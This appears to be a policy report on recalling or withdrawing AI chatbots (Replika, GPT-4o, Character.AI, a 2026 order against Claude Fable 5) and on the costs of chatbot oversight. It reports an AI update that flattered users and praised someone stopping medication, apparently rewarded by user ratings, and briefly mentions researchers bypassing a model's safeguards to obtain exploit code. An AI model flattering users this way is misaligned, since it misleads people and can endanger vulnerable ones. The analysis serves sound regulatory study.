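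Replika chatbots that had sent flirtatious messages the day before now replied with requests to change the subject. Users described "heartbreak" and sexual rejection, and moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. About seven weeks later, Replika's maker, Luka, let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

The best evidence on how the Replika update affected users comes from De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They compared posts in an online community of Replika users before and after the update, and found more expressions of mourning and signs of worse mental health afterwards. The timing makes the update a plausible cause. But people who post in such a forum are probably more attached than most users, and anyone who deleted the app without distress would be missing. The posts also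 cannot establish how many people needed treatment or recovered once their companions returned.

De Freitas and colleagues separately surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. The researchers acknowledge that their samples do not represent the general population. Nobody appears to have counted how many users moved to other apps after the change.

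The conditions for Replika's return were unusually clear. On 22 June 2023, twenty weeks after issuing its order, the Garante agreed to suspend it if Luka met six conditions. For example, Luka had to put an age gate on every registration page and prevent a child who had been rejected from immediately trying again with a different birth date. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. In July, Luka said it had complied. It had earlier promised that a reopened Italian service would offer romantic but not sexual content.

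None of the conditions concerned the adults who had lost a companion. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply with privacy law, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

### How users got round Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Garante also acted against ChatGPT, which OpenAI blocked in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using data on more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose, as did use of the Tor network, which hides a user's location.

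The comparison with other countries makes this some of the strongest evidence on any chatbot withdrawal. But it concerns programmers, who find tools for getting round a block easy to use, and a service they used for work. Lonely users of a companion chatbot might be less skilled with these tools but more determined. In either case, a national withdrawal affects fewer people than the regulator intends.

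### OpenAI's flattering update and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI made the fastest correction of a major chatbot fault, and no regulator had ordered it. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and applauding a person who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the chatbot's hidden instructions on 27 April and began rolling back the update the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

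In its account of the failure, OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's tone was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded agreement.

Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days of exposure could have mattered. OpenAI could investigate this by comparing how people in distress fared in conversations before, during and after the flattering update, but it has published no such study. The version it restored may not have been safe either. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so his parents' allegations concern earlier versions.

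GPT-4o's removal caused a stronger reaction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it replaced the older model in ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a working partner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

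*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the August protest. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had a close emotional bond with it. Lai found that losing the choice of model was an important reason individual complaints became a collective protest. The sample includes only people who chose to post, so it does not measure how common such distress was. Some users said they had moved to rival services, but neither OpenAI nor outside researchers appear to have published a count.

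### Character.AI's teenagers and Soulmate's adults

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit. They kept access to other features, including guided interactive stories. The company cited concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents, and was also facing the families' lawsuits. Under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, according to its chief executive. With about 20 million monthly users, that could mean up to 2 million young people.

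Some teenagers said online that they were losing their main source of comfort, while others admitted they had been spending too much time on the app. These posts don't show whether teenagers were better or worse off a few months later. Researchers could find out by comparing users just under 18 with those just over, who kept their access but were otherwise similar. The researchers would need Character.AI's help to recruit participants, and would have to ask about other chatbots, since a teenager who moved to a less careful service may have gained nothing.

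When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, Banks surveyed 58 of its adult users for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The sample is too small and self-selected to give a reliable estimate of how common this is, but it shows that closing an app does not necessarily end the relationship that worried the regulator.

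### The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a leading AI model offline, though for reasons unrelated to companionship. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general assistant, on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Reuters, 2026) reported the order the next day.

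The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to two models arrived at 5.21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fault as minor. In the company's own tests, eight other models, including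 two from OpenAI, could produce the same exploit.

The department acted under export-control law, using an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. The legal basis is doubtful because users receive answers to their prompts but never obtain the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

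On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

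The order was fast, but it is a poor model for a recall. The letter named no defect, so Anthropic could not know exactly what to fix. The order also applied to only one product, although others apparently had the same weakness. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no standard process for such cases and too few remedies short of a shutdown. According to an analysis in Lawfare, users worldwide lost trust, and rival developers advertised models that Washington could not switch off. How many customers left is unknown.

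| Withdrawal | Decision by | Notice | Who lost access | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika in Italy, 2023 | Garante | None | Users in Italy | Service could reopen on six conditions |
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | Luka, after the Italian order | None | Subscribers worldwide | Feature, for existing users only |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | None | All its users | Earlier version, within days |
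| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | ChatGPT users | Model, for paying users |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat, 2025 | Character.AI | 27 days | Under-18s | Nothing; other features remained |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Remaining ChatGPT users | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | None | All its users | Model with a stricter filter, after 19 days |

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

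European law has a more orderly procedure for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties under the act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU.

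Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. As in the negotiation over a treadmill, the two sides negotiate under the threat of withdrawal. Although it is called a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

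Under the article, the dialogue is only optional, and there is no specific test for withdrawal beyond its being "necessary and appropriate". The article also sets out no procedure for a withdrawn model to return.

For companion chatbots, the main difficulty is that Article 93 covers models, whereas the danger may come from an app's character, memory or hidden instructions. The act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health that can spread at scale, so it might cover a popular model that encouraged delusions in many services, but probably not a single app that turned a sound model into a manipulative companion. Article 79 suits an individual app better, because it lets national authorities make companies correct, withdraw or recall AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

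### Whether an age ban is a recall

Bernstein argues that proposals to ban companion chatbots for children are recalls. The bans would remove an unsafe product from one group of users until its maker redesigns it, while leaving customer-service bots and travel planners alone. Bernstein thinks calling them recalls would answer the complaint that they are paternalistic and put the burden on companies to prove their products safe. A recall would also allow time for a redesign. The longer a product stays on sale, the more attached its users become and the more painful later changes are.

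Bernstein's proposal goes further than age limits and would give a federal agency the power to recall chatbots, including those that adults use, supported by mandatory reports of harm. The government could act against foreign operators by requiring Apple and Google to remove their apps from American stores, or by pressuring payment companies.

A recall identifies a defect in a particular product and gives the company a way to correct it, but most age bans do neither. The federal GUARD Act, for example, would ban a category of chatbot for minors without anyone testing individual products. A company could avoid the ban by removing the companion features, but not by showing that its companion was safe. Bernstein also cites a New York bill that lists unsafe features, such as emotional appeals designed to create attachment. That bill is closer to a recall because a company can tell what it has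 to remove.

Bernstein's comparison with medicines is only partly useful. More than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But those companies know which trials to run. Bernstein would require makers of companion chatbots to prove that their products do not disrupt children's social development before returning them to the market. That is much harder to test than a treadmill guard, which engineers can check in an afternoon. A convincing study could take years and would require exposing some children to the product, so a recall under that standard would in practice be a ban.

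The claim that recall power works mainly as a threat is more persuasive. Peloton agreed to a recall less than three weeks after a public warning, without a formal order. But lawsuits and publicity can have a similar effect. Character.AI withdrew its main feature from teenagers although no American agency had clear power to recall it. The threat of a recall is also weaker if everyone knows that carrying it out will take years, as it did with Makena. The threat does little about hazards that the regulator has not heard of, so Bernstein is right to want mandatory reporting as well.

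A chatbot recall order should name the version and the behaviour at fault, describe the test that exposed it, and state the result that would end the order. For example, if a regulator found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 12 of 300 test conversations, it could lift the order once 3,000 new conversations of the same kind produced no such reply. That result would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. No quick test exists for effects on children's social development, so legislators should openly debate an age limit there and call it an age limit rather than a recall.

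### Choosing the least harmful remedy

| Remedy | Best suited to | Effect on attached users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A fault that arrived with a recent update | Usually small | The earlier version may have faults of its own |
| Feature removal | A fault confined to one function | Severe if the relationship depends on that function | The chatbot may seem to reject the user |
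| Age restriction | Dangers specific to children | Severe for children who rely on it | Children evade it, and adults remain exposed |
| Full withdrawal | A grave fault with no quick repair | Most severe | Users may move to something worse |

When a fault is new, the operator should usually try a rollback first, because it is fast and most users have had little time to get used to the faulty version. A rollback doesn't help if the fault has been there from the start, so the operator should then try to remove the dangerous behaviour while keeping the character's memories and manner. De Freitas and colleagues argue that users grieve when they feel that the companion they knew has gone. They expect users to be hurt if the companion suddenly turns cold, even if the operator has removed no feature.

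Before fully withdrawing a chatbot, a regulator should estimate where its users will go. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 4% of conversations with people at risk. If half of those people stop using chatbots and half move to a service that gives dangerous replies in 6% of such conversations, the number of dangerous replies falls by a quarter. If all of them move, it rises by half. A regulator that withdraws a companion chatbot should therefore test its likely replacements at the same time.

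Warning users before a chatbot is withdrawn reduces the shock but prolongs their exposure to harm. If a chatbot explains suicide methods, the operator should disable that ability the same day. If the concern is gradual dependence, a few weeks' notice is reasonable, with time limits that tighten over that period, as at Character.AI. The operator should let users save their conversations, explain honestly what is changing and offer human support to those in distress. It should also keep its records and the withdrawn version for investigators.

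None of these remedies works well for models that people have downloaded. Reddie notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can practically contain its distribution. A regulator could have apps based on the model removed from stores, ask hosting sites to take down the files, and press the developer to publish a safer version. But existing copies would keep running unless their owners chose to replace them. A recall of household heaters also depends on owners to act, but a downloaded model is harder to recall because anyone who has it can copy it.

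## What oversight costs and who pays

Inspections, reporting systems and recalls all need staff. Legislators often create duties without funding them, as they did with American food inspection.

### Food inspections that never happen

In August 2024 the FDA spent an average of $28,600 on each inspection of a high-risk American food facility, according to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (January 2025). Inspections cost an average of $14,900 at other American facilities and $38,700 at foreign ones.

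The FDA oversees about 17,000 high-risk food facilities and 58,000 others in the United States. The law requires it to inspect the high-risk facilities every three years and the others every five, which would take roughly 17,000 inspections a year and cost about $335 million at those prices. From 2018 to 2023, the agency averaged 8,353 inspections a year. Nearly a third of the visits it counted towards its targets were only attempts, such as trips to a factory that was closed.

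The FDA came close to its domestic inspection targets in 2018 and 2019, then fell far behind during the pandemic. In 2021 it missed the deadline for 49% of the high-risk facilities due for inspection. Its foreign target is 19,200 inspections a year, but it averaged 917. Meeting the foreign target would cost about $740 million a year, and FDA officials told GAO the target was unachievable.

GAO reported that the FDA had 432 investigators in July 2024, or 90% of its staffing ceiling. A year later, foreign food inspections were nearly 30% below the two previous years, according to Food Safety Magazine. In January 2026 the FDA was still missing both its domestic and foreign inspection targets, according to *GAO Report* (2026), a summary of a newer GAO review by the seafood trade group CFSI.

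A law that required officials to test every chatbot each year could fail in the same way. Legislators should publish an estimate of the staff needed to meet any inspection target, and fund those positions.

### Taxes, fees and company budgets

Taxpayers fund most food inspection. The FDA can charge a company for a repeat visit after a serious failure, but not for a routine inspection. The public pays for government inspectors at meat plants during normal hours, and the plants pay for overtime.

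Drug companies pay much more of the cost of their own regulation. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, and about $442,000 a year for most brand-name products already on sale. Such fees fund roughly two-thirds of its human drugs programme, including some safety monitoring after approval.

The companies also bear most of the cost of preparing safety reports. Researchers at Pfizer wrote in 2019 that processing these reports was the biggest cost in a company's drug-safety budget. The cost of a single report depends on how much follow-up it needs. If each took four hours of staff time at $125 an hour, it would cost $500, and a company with 100,000 reports a year would spend $50 million.

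The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't charge companies comparable fees, but companies do pay for the repairs and refunds in a recall. Congress gave the agency about $151 million in each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, or roughly 45 cents per American, and it had about 500 staff in 2024. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget to $135 million and moving its work into the health department.

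| System | Who funds the regulator | What companies pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Food factories | Taxpayers | Private audits; repeat visits after serious failures |
| Medicines | Companies, through fees, and taxpayers | Trials and safety reports |
| Household goods | Taxpayers | Repairs, refunds and penalties |
| Chatbots in California | Taxpayers, with some money from penalties | Risk assessments, audits and age checks |

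Fees can make a regulator dependent on the industry it oversees. Critics of the FDA have long argued that industry fees push it to approve drugs faster. But a company can replace an auditor it hired who finds fault, whereas it cannot withhold a fixed fee it owes to a government fund because an examiner does. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, similarly recovers its costs from companies with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue, unless they earn less than £10 million of it in Britain.

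### California's missing estimate

California legislators passed Adam's Law without a full estimate of its cost. In May 2026 the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the bill, SB 1119, to bring "significant" one-time costs for the Attorney General to write regulations and "major" annual costs to report on audits, but it gave no figure for either. The committee did not know how many operators served the state, though it cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide.

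Two days after the Senate hearing, an Assembly committee considered a bill with similar duties. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) put the cost of writing the regulations at no less than the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Enforcement would cost at least that much each year if the Department of Justice hired staff for it, and probably nothing if the department brought no cases. A low cost estimate for a safety law may therefore mean only that nobody expects the state to enforce it.

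Both estimates are now out of date because the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) dropped the audit regulations, the annual report and researchers' access to audit data. This removed most of the "major" annual cost and much of the information it would have paid for. The Attorney General will still need staff to read consumers' complaints and the audit summaries.

Staff costs are clearer for an earlier bill. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $100,000 a year for expert consultants. The state's Department of Finance estimated the total at $280,000 in the first year and $507,000 a year afterwards, according to GovTech. Without the consultants, the later figure works out to about $200,000 a year per employee. The committee also estimated that a day in court costs the state about $10,500, so a ten-day trial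 would cost about $105,000.

Collecting statistics costs far less. The health department told legislators it could gather and publish the crisis-referral data with its existing staff, according to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 243*. That is plausible for a yearly table of totals, but not for a system that must follow up individual deaths.

Penalties will bring in some money, which under Adam's Law goes to the office of the prosecutor who brought the case, or to a special enforcement fund if the Attorney General brought it. Penalties are an unreliable way to fund routine work, because a year without a major case brings in nothing. This arrangement also gives prosecutors a financial reason to prefer large penalties to quiet corrections.

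### Estimates from Europe and Australia

Foreign estimates are of limited use because they cover other products or much broader duties. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. Most companion chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, and none of these figures includes weeks of test conversations with clinicians.

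In 2023, Australia's government raised the eSafety Commissioner's base funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. This money covers work on all kinds of online harm, including image-based abuse and terrorist material, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of overseeing chatbots.

### An illustrative budget

The illustrative budget below is for a state the size of California. It covers a reporting office, a yearly round of undercover tests and a yearly audit of each large operator. The workloads and audit prices are assumptions. Each staff member costs $200,000 a year, as in the estimate for AB 1064, and works 1,600 productive hours, which comes to $125 an hour.

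The reporting office spends four hours on each report, checking for duplicates, coding the harm and contacting the operator or family. It also has fixed costs of $1.5 million a year: $800,000 for four specialists and $700,000 for a secure database.

The testing programme employs three permanent staff and holds 3,000 half-hour conversations with each service, running each of ten scripts 300 times. Software plays the user in 90% of the conversations, at $1 each, and people play the user in the rest. Two clinicians, each paid $150 an hour, review 5% of the transcripts, and each spends 15 minutes per transcript. Phones, accounts and subscriptions cost $5,000 per service. Testing each additional service costs about $38,000.

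The state assigns the auditors and pays them from a central fund. It spends another 10% of the audit fees on unannounced rechecks and employs two people to run the programme.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Services tested | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Operators audited | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Price of one audit | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| **Cost of reporting office** | $2.0 million | $4.0 million | $11.5 million |
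| **Cost of undercover tests** | $1.0 million | $1.4 million | $4.4 million |
| **Cost of audits** | $1.3 million | $4.8 million | $16.9 million |
| **Total a year** | $4.3 million | $10.2 million | $32.8 million |

The audit price is the weakest assumption, because California's first chatbot audits are not due until 2029 and there is little market to observe. Doubling the price would add $4.4 million to the central total. Auditing every two years, as Adam's Law requires, would save $2.2 million a year on average. If each report took eight hours instead of four, the reporting office would cost $2.5 million more. If people held all the test conversations, the tests would cost $4.7 million instead of $1.4 million.

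The tests are the cheapest of the three programmes in every column, and they are the only one that would let officials see directly how a chatbot behaves. A state with little money should probably start with them and a small reporting office. The budget leaves out lawsuits, conversations that continue for months and repeat tests after a correction, all of which could be expensive.

The central estimate of the total cost is about what the FDA would spend on 360 inspections of high-risk food facilities. If eight large operators split it equally, each would pay about $1.3 million a year, or roughly 0.25% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Charging operators by number of users would be fairer than an equal split, since a small companion app may account for few of the reports.

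Whether the programmes are worth the money depends on what they prevent. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that value, the benefits would cover the central budget if the programmes prevented one death a year, and the high budget if they prevented three. Nobody has shown that such programmes would prevent that many deaths. The calculation also omits costs outside the government's budget.

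Regulators have few resources compared with the industry. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The three programmes would cost one state about as much as the federal government spent on its main technical body for AI safety.

### Needless crisis interventions

A more sensitive detection system finds more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are safe. A chatbot that had 10 million weekly users and wrongly flagged 0.05% of them each week would produce 260,000 false alarms a year. If each user only saw a hotline number, the harm would be a few seconds of irritation. If 1% of the alarms led to a police visit, officers would make 2,600 needless visits, some of them frightening or dangerous.

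Supporters of sensitive detection reply that a missed case can end in death. That risk justifies showing a hotline number readily, but not calling the police on weak evidence. Adam's Law allows for this distinction. When an operator decides that a child faces a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. The crisis line is the safer choice in uncertain cases, because an operator cannot always recognize that risk and a mistaken alert could reveal a child's sexuality or a report of abuse at home.

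### Delayed improvements

Required testing can delay good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose a new version would cut dangerous replies from 4% to 2%, and people at risk have 100,000 conversations a month with the chatbot. Each month of delay would then cause 2,000 more dangerous replies.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug amendments had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching Americans each year, with little gain in quality. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the amendments and had also occurred in other countries.

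Delaying chatbot updates can also protect users from bad ones, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. Bernstein adds that a company that slows down alone loses users to its competitors, while a common rule slows everyone. A common rule therefore addresses the loss of users, but it still delays real safety improvements. Legislators could let operators release urgent safety corrections immediately and finish the assessment within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Adam's Law contains no such exception, so an operator that makes a large correction must assess it before releasing it.

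### Lost access for people who benefit

Some users say that chatbots help them. Bernstein cites a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues that surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 30 of them (3%) reported that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group and did not include people who had left Replika after a bad experience. But a regulator that counts only reported harms would overlook users who report such benefits.

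Fear of lost access also led Governor Newsom to veto AB 1064, although he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" in his veto message, which is reproduced in the California Assembly's *AB 2023 (Wicks and Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

Bernstein replies that any relief from loneliness may be temporary, and that early research suggests young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots. This is a reasonable concern about children who use chatbots heavily, but the evidence is limited and gives little reason to cut off adults who use them moderately.

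Adam's Law is less restrictive than a ban, but it will still disadvantage some teenagers. A child without a linked parent account cannot change the default settings, so a 17-year-old who is estranged from their parents is limited to two hours a day. The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, except for products the FDA regulates as medical devices. That should prevent some dangerous advice, but it could also lead operators to block ordinary help with anxiety for teenagers who cannot afford a therapist. To detect such effects, a regulator should survey young people who lose access as well as count harms among those who keep it.

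### Burdens on small firms

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies because much of the work is the same however many users they have. A $200,000 bill for lawyers, testing and records would equal 10% of revenue at a company that earned $2 million, but 0.04% at one that earned $500 million. The American Innovators Network raised this objection to SB 1119, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

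Bernstein replies that companies already collect the necessary data for advertising and model training, and can use AI to monitor their products cheaply, so the question is whether they have to share the data. This argument is persuasive for user numbers, hours of use, model versions and referral counts, which an operator can take from existing records. It is less persuasive for injuries and deaths, which advertising data does not show and which a small company may have no staff to investigate.

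Gailmard and colleagues propose a narrow reporting duty, partly to keep these costs down. The regulator could also do the clinical follow-up itself, so that a small operator would only have to supply records and answer questions.

Adam's Law reduces compliance costs in other ways besides exempting smaller operators from audits until 2032. A company may write one risk assessment for a group of comparable chatbots, or reuse an assessment it made under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. Operators that exclude children avoid most of the duties (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Excluding children is a reasonable choice for a startup that cannot afford safeguards, but it may leave them with fewer services, mostly from the largest companies.

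### Age checks

An operator that excludes children must still identify which users are children. Adam's Law requires every operator to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, Apple, Google and other companies that run operating systems and app stores do much of this work. A separate California law requires them to send the app a signal that places the user in one of four age groups. In a 2026 letter, a business coalition led by CalChamber welcomed this approach because it spares companies the cost of building a second verification system.

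The signal may not be available in web browsers, in which case the operator must meet a standard that the Attorney General is still writing. According to Eichen and Leong, the proposed rules would accept facial age estimation, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. A user's own statement of age would not be enough. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to meet Colorado's requirements, so operators may not have to pay for two systems.

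In a 2023 ruling on age checks for pornography sites in Texas, a federal judge cited a price of at least $40,000 per 100,000 checks, or 40 cents each. At that price, checking 10 million browser users would cost $4 million, eight times the central estimate for an audit in the budget above. The burden on users is harder to price. Some adults have no identification or will not give it to a service that also holds their private conversations. Facial age estimation makes mistakes, especially near the age of 18. If it wrongly classed 2% of 10 million adults as children, 200,000 people would have to prove their age another way or accept a child's limits.

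Critics also argue that children will evade the checks. Bernstein answers that the checks are meant to exclude children by default and give companies a reason to enforce this, even though some children will get through. That is a fair standard for judging the checks, but it does not justify collecting more information than they need. The state should favour methods that reveal only an age group, and require operators to delete any identity document or facial image as soon as the check is complete.
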